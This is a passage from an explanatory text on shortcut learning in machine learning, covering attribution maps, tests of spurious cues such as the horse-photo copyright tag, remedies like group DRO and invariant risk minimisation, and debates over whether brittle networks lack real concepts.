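A cue that matters only in close cases can get a low score. In the invented skin collection, adding a ruler would change the verdict only for lesions that were between 14% and 69% likely to be malignant based on appearance alone. If a test set were mostly obviously harmless moles, the ruler's score would be close to zero.

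An edit can also make a model fail for reasons unrelated to the cue, so a milder edit, such as holding the Pong opponent still instead of hiding it, gives better evidence.

### Comparing examples where cue and label conflict

Some cues, such as whether a mammogram is American or British, are hard to edit, but researchers can sort the existing images by source and diagnosis instead. In the mammography study, 31.4% of the British test exams showed cancer, compared with 0.9% of the American ones, so a network could improve its score on the combined exams by recognising their source.

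Tsue and colleagues calculated the network's AUC on two artificial test sets. In the first, the source matched the diagnosis, because all the cancers were British and all the healthy exams American. The second reversed this. The AUC was 0.367 higher on the first set. On all the exams together it was 0.945, but only 0.838 on the American exams and 0.892 on the British ones. The pneumonia X-rays from several hospitals showed the same pattern.

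This method needs a label for the cue on every example, and the conflicting group is often small. The American test set contained only 102 cancers. The groups may also differ in something besides the cue, such as how advanced the cancers are, and then it isn't clear from the scores which difference is responsible.

### How attribution maps are made

All of these tests start with a suspected shortcut, but an attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, needs only a trained model and an input. It is the same size as the input and scores each pixel by its importance to the model's answer.

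The simplest version is the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead divides the output among the pixels. It starts at the last layer and works backwards, giving each unit a share of the relevance in proportion to its contribution:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

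Here R is relevance and z is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer. If a unit with a relevance of 6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two units in the previous layer, those units get relevances of 4 and 2. The pixels' relevances add up to the output.

Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can rank the same inputs differently. For the model f = 2x₁ + x₂ at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 5, the gradient is 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, but their contributions to the output, which LRP measures, are 2 and 5. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change in an input rather than its contribution to the current output.

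### The tag on the horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used LRP on two classifiers for PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of photographs in 20 categories. One was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises small patches of the picture and applies a linear rule. Their average precision on horses was almost equal, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

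The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag from the same website. When the team removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the deep network. Later accounts often omit this difference. Tsue and colleagues, for example, cite the study as showing that neural networks used the tags.

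The deep network had a different shortcut, which the team missed when it looked through maps for all 20 categories. The team found it with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which shrinks the maps and groups similar ones automatically, so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of maps. One group of aeroplane pictures had high relevance along the top and bottom edges. The network needed square inputs, so the team had filled the space above and below wide pictures with copies of the border pixels. For aeroplanes, that usually produced plain bands of sky.

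The team again tested the shortcut by editing the pictures. Filling the bands with random noise lowered the aeroplane score more than any other method they tried, while plain sky blue lowered it much less. On pictures without aeroplanes, sky-blue bands raised the score. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves, so this shortcut was weaker than the horse tag.

The horse pictures also show how comparing groups can mislead. Both classifiers recognised horses more often in pictures with show-jumping hurdles than in pictures without them, which suggests both used the hurdles. But the deep network's maps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees. Pictures with hurdles tend to show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and that view may be easier to recognise. Erasing the hurdles would have been a stronger test than the maps.

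### The husky and the wolf

Perhaps the most familiar example of a map exposing a shortcut involves a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately made a bad classifier to test whether people would notice the fault. They picked 20 training pictures so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a logistic regression on features from an existing network.

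LIME divides a picture into patches, hides different combinations of them and records the classifier's outputs. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs and displays the patches with the largest weights. In an experiment, 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten predictions, first without LIME's explanations and then with them. The predictions included a husky in snow labelled as a wolf and a wolf without snow labelled as a husky.

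| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group answered the questions twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from a second look. Nearly half of the students had also thought of snow unaided. The experiment is good evidence that a map can draw attention to a visible cue, but it doesn't show how often classifiers learn such cues by accident. Retellings tend to omit that the fault was deliberate. Lapuschkin's paper and Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study, for example, both mention the snow without saying so.

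The same paper also describes a shortcut that was not introduced on purpose. A classifier trained to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism scored 94.0% on its own test set but 57.3% on websites about the same subjects. It had relied on details such as names and message headers. A version trained without many of these details scored 88.6% on the original test and 69.0% on the websites. People without training in machine learning were good at picking the version that did better on the websites from explanations of the classifiers' predictions.

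### Maps that barely depend on the network

A saliency map can look convincing just because it outlines the object, even if it doesn't reflect what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that explains what the network learned should change drastically as the weights are replaced.

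Plain gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, as did maps from GradCAM, which scores regions using the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on its way back through the network, gave nearly the same map even when every weight was random. So did Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM. The maps from these two methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training.

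Some methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and another, integrated gradients, does something similar over a range of brightness levels. After randomisation, their maps still showed the outline of a bird, but the positive and negative scores no longer matched the originals. Much of the outline comes from the picture itself, because a pixel with a value of zero scores zero whatever its gradient.

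In a second check, the team trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had learned to recognise its shape.

Researchers still use the randomisation check, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that passing it is a minimum requirement. A pass shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but people can still misread the map.

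### Testing the story behind a map in Breakout

Saliency maps of game-playing agents are especially easy to misread, because people tend to explain a highlighted object by assuming the agent has a plan for it. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with a further experiment.

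One popular claim is that Breakout agents aim for tunnels. Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that relevance moved from the ball to the paddle and then to the corners of the wall during training, and took this as a sign of strategy. Atrey and colleagues trained their own agent, whose saliency map also highlighted a gap in the bricks. They reasoned that if the agent recognised tunnels, the highlight should follow the gap when they moved it.

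They used Toybox to shift the bricks sideways. The highlight on the gap grew weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The highlight therefore depended heavily on where the gap was, which fits the earlier Toybox tests in which agents kept sending the ball to one part of the screen. The experiment doesn't show what Lapuschkin's agent had learned, since it used a different agent and different kinds of map.

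In the maze game Amidar, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score display, reset it repeatedly, replaced it with random values or made it count down, without changing the rest of the game. The agent earned fewer points in every case, usually because it died early. It therefore depended on the displayed score, perhaps as a clock for a memorised route, since the game runs the same way every time. The maps had correctly identified a surface cue, but the highlight looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly, so it didn't show how the agent used the score.

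The team also had the impression that enemies were highlighted more strongly as they came closer to the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and highlighting, and moving the enemies made almost no difference.

### In the data, in the network and in the answer

People often confuse three findings: that a cue is present in the data, that the network encodes it, and that the output depends on it. The mammography study measured all three for one cue, the source of the exam. The table compares the original network with one that Tsue and colleagues trained on data in which each country contributed the same number of cancers and the same number of healthy exams.

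| What the test shows | How the team tested it | Original network | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The images reveal the source | Train a separate network to name the source | AUC 0.954 | same images |
| The cancer network encodes the source | Predict the source from the network's last features | AUC 0.872 | AUC 0.692 |
| The answers vary with the source | Compare exams where source and diagnosis agree or conflict | AUC gap of 0.367 | AUC gap of 0.092 |

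The test in the middle row is called a probe. Researchers keep the network fixed and train a simple classifier on its internal features. A successful probe shows that those features contain the information, but the network's final layer may ignore it. For example, if that layer receives a core feature h₁ and a cue h₂ and calculates f = 1 × h₁ + 0 × h₂, a probe can read the cue perfectly from h₂, but changing the cue alone never changes the answer.

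Tsue and colleagues blur this distinction when they discuss the two models of X-ray scanner in their data. A probe identified the scanner with an AUC of 0.680, and they took this to imply that the network used the scanner to predict cancer. Their group comparison, which found gaps of 0.083 and 0.102 in the two countries, is better evidence, although exams from the two scanners may also differ in other ways.

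If changing only the cue changes the output, the network must carry some information about the cue, even if a simple probe fails to find it. But this does not prove that the cue was correlated with the label in the training data, a question the Heidelberg experiments left open.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Most of these tests require researchers to guess the cue before they can decide what to erase, what to paste in, or how to sort the examples. Tsue and colleagues could check markers, countries, exam types and scanners because they had records of each, but they warn that a model may use a cue nobody has recorded.

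Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study found attribution maps much less useful when investigators don't already suspect a particular shortcut. They added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. On hand X-rays with the tag, maps from models that relied on it resembled an ideal map of the tag alone, with similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81 on a scale where identical images score 1. Maps from models that ignored the tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61. Guided backpropagation had the highest score in both cases, probably because it picks out any sharp edge. None of the methods reliably detected the blur. A map shows only which parts of an image a model uses, so a highlighted background looks the same whether the model relies on its content or its sharpness.

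The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. When participants had not been warned about possible cues, the median rating for classifiers that relied on a planted cue was 4 out of 5 without explanations and 3 with them. Participants clearly rejected these classifiers, with a median of 2, only when they had been warned and also had results from a method that tests for a concept the user names in advance. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to reveal unknown cues.

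Comparing networks trained with different random seeds is another way to look for problems without first naming a cue. Pairs of D'Amour's ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary ImageNet pictures in 113 categories, and on 50.9% of pictures of the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Some of the increase is unavoidable because the networks make far more mistakes on the unusual pictures. Disagreement can show that the training data allowed more than one solution, but it cannot expose a cue that every network has learned. If a cue is as predictive and easy to learn as a ruler beside a melanoma, all 50 networks may give the same wrong answer.

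## What reduces shortcuts, and by how much

How well a remedy works depends largely on what the designer knows about the cue. Some methods, like the unlearning that Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tried on skin images, need every training image labelled for the cue. Others need fewer labels or none.

### When every training picture has a cue label

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to study this case in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes or forests. Only 5% of the training pictures have a background that doesn't match the bird, and 56 of the 4,795 show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water.

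Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the pictures, so those 56 hardly count. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here L_g is the average loss in group g. Training only on the current worst group at each step tends to be unstable, so the method gives every group a weight q_g and alternates between two updates:

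$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q L_g}}{\sum_{h} q_{h}\, e^{\eta_q L_{h}}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta)$$

The first update multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of a step size times that group's loss, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The second is ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss. In practice, the program estimates both updates from a few examples at a time.

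The table shows one update of the weights, with invented losses and a step size of 0.5. All four groups start with a weight of 25%.

| Group | Training pictures | Share of pictures | Loss | Multiplier | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 0.1 | 1.05 | 19% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0.8 | 1.49 | 27% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 1.2 | 1.82 | 33% |
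| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 0.3 | 1.16 | 21% |

Waterbirds on land now have a third of the total weight, compared with 1.2% in ordinary training. If the losses stayed the same, ten such updates would raise their weight to 87%. In a real run, their loss falls as the network learns from them, so their weight grows more slowly.

On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4%, but average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, where the background is still a useful clue, so a network that ignores the background should lose some accuracy. On CelebA, where the cue for blond hair is the person's sex, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 88.9%. On MNLI's sentence pairs, where words such as "never" hint at contradiction, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.4% to 77.7%.

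These gains also depended on keeping the network from memorising the training pictures. With the usual settings, group DRO scored 41.1% on the worst CelebA group, the same as ordinary training. The network had memorised the pictures, so the loss was close to zero in every group and changing the groups' weights had little effect. Sagawa and colleagues prevented this by stopping training early or by penalising large parameters 1,000 to 10,000 times as strongly as usual. The strong penalty hurt ordinary training, which had a worst-group accuracy of 21.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 84.6% for group DRO.

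A simpler alternative is to show the network examples from each group equally often. With this method, accuracy on the worst group was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, but 64.8% on MNLI, slightly below ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues think the method overemphasised the rare group in MNLI at the expense of the others.

Group DRO can tolerate imperfect cue labels. In one CelebA test, the researchers replaced the label for sex with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the exact labels and 37.8% for ordinary training.

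The make-up of a labelled group can also change after training if, for example, the new waterbirds on land belong to different species. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that the worst-group accuracy of a competing method, PDE, fell by about 34.7% on CelebA when the make-up of the smallest group shifted.

### When only a small set has cue labels

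An ordinary network's mistakes can replace many of the missing labels. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that trains two networks. The first trains only briefly, so that it picks up the easy cue without memorising the exceptions. The second trains on the whole dataset, with the pictures that the first got wrong repeated many times.

On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These made up 19.1% of its mistakes, so it misclassified about 260 pictures in total. Repeating all of those pictures in training raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%. When the researchers replaced each one with a random picture from the same group, accuracy fell only to 86.0%, so the benefit came mostly from changing the mix of groups.

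The method still needs some group labels to choose how long to train the first network and how often to repeat the examples it got wrong. Liu and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, worse than ordinary training with well-chosen settings. A small validation set can be enough, since 119 labelled pictures gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% on Waterbirds.

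*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) points out that even methods designed to work without group labels commonly use them to select the final model. A method said to need no group labels may therefore do without them only during training.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, use the labelled pictures for training as well. They train a network in the ordinary way, then discard its last layer and keep the rest fixed. They take equal numbers of labelled pictures from each group and use them to fit a new last layer, a logistic regression on the network's features. They repeat this with ten different balanced samples and average the weights.

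The table compares the three methods. Baseline results from ordinary training vary between papers, as the ranges show, so the final score is more reliable than the size of the improvement.

| Method | Where it needs group labels | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | nowhere, except to choose settings in some papers | 63.7–74.9% | 97.0–98.1% | 46.9–47.8% | 94.9–95.6% |
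| Group DRO | training and validation sets | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| Just Train Twice | validation set | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | validation set, also used to fit the last layer | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Another simple method in the same comparison discards training examples until all the groups are the same size. On Waterbirds this leaves 56 pictures in each of four groups, or 224 in total, which is less than 5% of the data, yet worst-group accuracy was 89.1%. All the Waterbirds networks had trained on ImageNet first, which probably explains why so few pictures were enough. On MNLI the method reached only 68.9%, well below group DRO.

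### Core features that the network learns but underuses

As in Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments, the success of retraining the last layer suggests that the network had already learned the core features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this more directly with a network trained on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. It scored 38.4% on its worst group. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it scored 94%, almost as much as a network trained with balanced backgrounds (94.7%). The first network could tell the birds apart, but it had given more weight to the background.

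The bird features may have come from the earlier training on ImageNet. To check, the researchers trained smaller networks from scratch on pictures like those Shah's team used. Each picture had a digit above a harder image, and the harder image always matched the label. When the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, a network given a new last layer could classify the bottom images almost as well as one trained on those images alone. When the digit always matched the label and the bottom images were cars and trucks, the network with a new last layer classified them less well. This fits the theory of gradient starvation.

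A reliance on texture is also harder to correct in this way. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on the repainted ImageNet pictures, the network's shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, well short of the 81% reached by training the whole network on them. Retraining the last layer also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 76.0% to 65.1%.

### Using differences between data sources

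Hospitals, cameras and countries often differ in how strongly a surface cue correlates with the label, while the core feature relates to the label in the same way everywhere. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) exploits this difference. The designer has to know which source, or environment, each example came from, but doesn't have to identify the cue.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, look for features on which the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. Their practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

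$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w\,\Phi) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here Φ is the network's output, R^e is its loss in environment e, and w multiplies every output. If scaling all the outputs up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the derivative there is not zero, which adds a penalty. The number λ sets its strength.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on the coloured digits, which they designed. In training, the colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, while the shape of the digit agrees 75% of the time in both. A network that uses only colour does best on the combined data by being 85% confident in every answer, which makes it overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second. Its output is ±log(0.85/0.15), or about ±1.73, so the derivatives are 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80)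 = 0.087 and 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.90) = −0.087. If a network uses only shape and is 75% confident, its confidence matches its accuracy in both environments, so its penalty is zero.

The colour rule still has the lower ordinary loss, totalling 0.85 over the two environments compared with 1.12 for the shape rule. The sum of the squared derivatives is only 0.015, so IRM keeps the colour shortcut unless λ exceeds about 19.

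On the test with reversed colours, a network scored 17.1% after ordinary training and 66.9% after IRM, not far below the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits.

The theoretical guarantee requires much more than this experiment suggests. It covers linear models and needs many environments that differ in enough ways. For example, with 100 input dimensions and features that keep 50 of them, it needs more than 50 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues tried but failed to prove that the result extends to nonlinear networks.

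### Fair comparisons with ordinary training

By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of methods for improving results on data from new sources, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight alternatives under the same conditions on seven image datasets. Each dataset contained several domains, such as photographs and sketches, or camera traps in different places. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain at a time for testing and trained on the others. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

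They also varied how they chose among the 20 networks. One way used only held-out examples from the training domains, which are all a designer facing a new domain would have. The other used examples from the test domain, which gives each method information it would not normally have. The table shows some of the results. CORAL is a method that makes the means and covariances of the features similar across domains.

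| Method | Coloured digits, chosen on training domains | Coloured digits, chosen on test domain | All seven datasets, chosen on training domains | All seven datasets, chosen on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.0% | 58.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 70.2% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 52.0% | 61.2% | 65.5% | 68.4% |
| CORAL | 51.7% | 57.6% | 67.2% | 69.1% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average, however they chose the settings. On the coloured digits, IRM was clearly better only when they used the test domain to choose the settings. The colour rule works well on the training domains, so picking the network that is most accurate there tends to discard the networks that ignore colour. They therefore argue that a method is incomplete if it doesn't specify how to choose its settings.

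Group DRO's score in this comparison is consistent with its success on Waterbirds, where the groups separated out the pictures whose cue and label disagreed. Here each group was a whole domain. The comparison also includes failures that shortcuts don't cause. A network trained on photographs may fail on sketches because it has never learned what a sketched dog looks like, and discarding a surface cue would not teach it that.

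Recent results have not changed the picture much. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists several studies in which ordinary training on the combined data was hard to beat, including one from 2025 in which a better-tuned version, ERM++, outperformed all the recent methods on this benchmark. *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) set new records on two of the datasets, but only by 0.7 points on PACS (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and 1.8 points on the camera-trap pictures. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) collected results for PACS in which ordinary training scored 85.5%, IRM 83.5% and SagNet, a method from 2021, 86.3%.

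Progress on known shortcuts is harder to judge. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that researchers often develop remedies under different names and assumptions, and seldom compare them with similar remedies.

### Removing one cue can expose another

A designer can edit a cue in the training data instead of labelling it. For example, training on pictures with random backgrounds breaks the link between background and label. Engineers increasingly use generative models to make such edits and a second model to check that each edit has not changed the object. The edits cover only the cues that a person or program has proposed.

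Removing some shortcuts but not others can make some errors worse. Suppose a skin classifier adds up points and calls a lesion cancer if the total is positive. In this invented example, the lesion's appearance adds 4 points if it looks malignant and subtracts 4 if it looks benign. Ink adds 5 points if present and subtracts 5 if absent, and a ruler adds or subtracts 3 in the same way. A benign-looking mole with ink and no ruler scores −4 + 5 − 3 = −2, so the network correctly calls it benign. If the designer trains the network to ignore rulers and the other values stay the same, the mole scores −4 + 5 = +1 and the network calls it cancer, because the absence of a ruler no longer offsets the ink.

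In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) analyses this effect, known as Whac-a-Mole, in a simple linear model. In that model, covering another cue can never lower worst-group accuracy, but it can make the network fail on a group it used to get right. In the skin example, the worst case is a benign mole with both ink and a ruler. Covering the ruler improves its score from +4 to +1, which is still wrong. Covering the ink instead would fix every group, because the lesion's 4 points outweigh the ruler's 3. It is therefore best to cover the strongest cue first, and the designer can stop once the core feature outweighs the remaining cues combined.

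The theory correctly predicted the direction of 99.4% of 19,200 accuracy changes in simulations of the linear model. Deep networks trained on cat and dog pictures with four planted cues showed signs of the same effect. How cues interact in less controlled data is still unclear. *MiMu* (2025), which tries to reduce several shortcuts at once, says the effects of their interactions are unknown.

Faulty edits are a second danger. Suppose a program changes the background of a waterbird picture and accidentally turns the bird into a landbird, but the picture keeps its old label. The bird now contradicts the label, while any cue the edit left alone still agrees with it. If that cue has no exceptions in the training data, it now predicts the labels better than the bird does. In one of Alavi's simulations, a single faulty edit among 1,000 otherwise perfect examples reduced worst-group accuracy to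 zero after 873 training steps. One real exception to the cue is enough to make the linear model use the core feature again, and a penalty on large weights also helps.

Alavi's full method looks for likely cues in the network's own mistakes, so it doesn't need group labels. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, a similar dataset with two cues, it beat methods that use group labels when it could choose from the exact edits that reverse each benchmark's cues. With edits made by a generative model, it beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits.

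### Training on broader data

Training on much more varied data can weaken many spurious correlations at once, even if no one has identified them, just as varied levels helped game-playing agents. The best-known example is CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. On the new ImageNet test set that Recht's team collected, accuracy drops by about 12 percentage points for most networks trained on ImageNet, but by only 6 for CLIP.

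CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested which of them mattered. They measured effective robustness, which corrects for the tendency of more accurate networks to do better on shifted tests too:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

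For a given ImageNet accuracy, the function β gives the expected accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet network on the shifted test set. If ordinary networks that score 75% on ImageNet usually score 63% on the shifted test set, a network that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on the shifted test set has an effective robustness of 6 points.

To test the role of language, the team recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures from the photo site Flickr. A network trained on these pictures with the text, as CLIP is, was no more robust than one trained with ordinary class labels. The team also searched the captions of 15 million web photographs for the names of ImageNet classes, used the matches as labels and discarded the text. A network trained on these labels was about as accurate as one trained by CLIP's method on the same collection.

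Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the greater diversity of its training images. Dataset size alone does not explain the gain, because earlier studies found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Captions helped indirectly by making it possible to use varied images that nobody had sorted into classes.

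Engineers can lose some of this benefit when they adapt a pretrained network to a narrower task. Fang and colleagues cite a study in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during fine-tuning. A hospital that fine-tunes a broadly trained network on its own skin photographs could also teach it the link between rulers and cancer found in those photographs. According to the 2024 survey, it remains unclear how best to reduce shortcuts when engineers fine-tune a network after large-scale pretraining.

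Large pretrained networks may also depend on fewer cues than a picture offers. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a swan, which a person can recognise by its head, neck or wings. Their method finds the regions whose removal pushes a network towards a wrong answer, covers them, and trains the network on the altered pictures with the original labels. With a version of CLIP, this raised accuracy by 5.7% on ImageNet and by 18.0% on ImageNet-R, a collection of art and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

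The gains suggest that CLIP had been underusing useful evidence, but they don't show that it had been relying on shortcuts. A swan's head is a core feature rather than a shortcut, even if a network depends on it too heavily. The more varied training pictures could also have improved accuracy for other reasons.

Standard tests may also overstate how well such networks handle new conditions. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the usual benchmarks are not challenging enough for networks of CLIP's scale, possibly because the pretraining data included similar or identical images. If a sketch was in that data, testing on it does not measure how well the network handles an unfamiliar kind of picture.

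## What brittleness shows about generalisation

Engineers usually treat a shortcut as a fault to repair. Some cognitive scientists and AI researchers draw a larger conclusion from the same failures, which is that the systems never had the concepts their designers hoped to teach them. The argument has four steps:

1. The system does well on a benchmark.
2. A change that makes no difference to the task causes it to fail.
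3. A system that had the relevant concept would not have failed.
4. The system therefore lacks the concept, and its score does not measure the ability in the benchmark's name.

### The case for missing concepts

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) describes a concept as a model of a class of things that people can put to new uses. Someone who sees one example of an unfamiliar handwritten character can recognise other people's versions of it, draw new ones, divide it into strokes and invent related characters. A network trained on 6,000 examples of each digit can name digits with an error rate of 0.2%, close to human accuracy, but it has learned only to name them.

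Their second example is Frostbite, the Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. A DQN agent trained on 924 hours of play, nearly 500 times as much as the professional player it was compared with, but reached less than 10% of the professional's performance. Later versions reached 96%, again after very long training. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play and then matched the professional within 20 minutes. A person can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or only just beating a friend, whereas the agent would need retraining. Lake and colleagues add that changing the objects' colours would ruin the agent's play. They did not test this, but the HackAtari experiments later tried such changes on other agents.

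In *Deep Learning*, Marcus calls it an "overattribution" to say that a Breakout agent understands walls or tunnels. Comparative psychologists use the term for reading too much into an animal's behaviour. He makes the same point about language with an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang on SQuAD, a benchmark in which a system must find the answer to a question in a passage. One system correctly picked out John Elway as the quarterback in Super Bowl XXXIII. Jia and Liang then added an irrelevant sentence to the passage about another quarterback in a made-up game. Sentences like this cut the average accuracy of 16 models from 75% to 36%.

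Mitchell (2021) makes the argument most fully in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. She says these systems often cannot transfer what they have learned to new situations because they learn shortcuts instead of the concepts we are trying to teach them. She also argues that the names of benchmarks mislead people about what high scores mean. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", such as calling the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. He suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. Mitchell applies his complaint to benchmarks with names like the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When machines outscored people on such tests, headlines said computers were becoming better readers than humans, although the tests covered only a narrow part of reading and often allowed shortcuts.

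In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on cases where a system fails. He argues that with enough training data or built-in knowledge, engineers can make a system as skilled at a task as they like. We can infer that a person who plays chess well has a general ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing chess, but we can't infer this about a chess program, which did not acquire its skill in the same way. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before.

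By this definition, even a chess program that could handle every change to the board would not count as intelligent. Chollet accepts that a score on one task is a good measure when that task, as specified, is all anyone wants done. His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of unfamiliar puzzles meant to be easy for people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence, which is similar to Chollet's complaint about chess.

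### Changes that only people consider irrelevant

The argument holds only if the system did well before the change. The raised-paddle experiment doesn't establish this well because it has no baseline score, but many of the other cases, such as the Atari agent that fell from 302 points to 3, don't have this problem.

It also requires a change that is irrelevant to the task. Few people would dispute that a raised paddle or a ruler beside a mole is irrelevant, but this is less clear for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them. A person usually sees no difference, and Mitchell cites such errors as a sign that the networks do not understand what they process.

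Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer another explanation. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it goes with the label on average:

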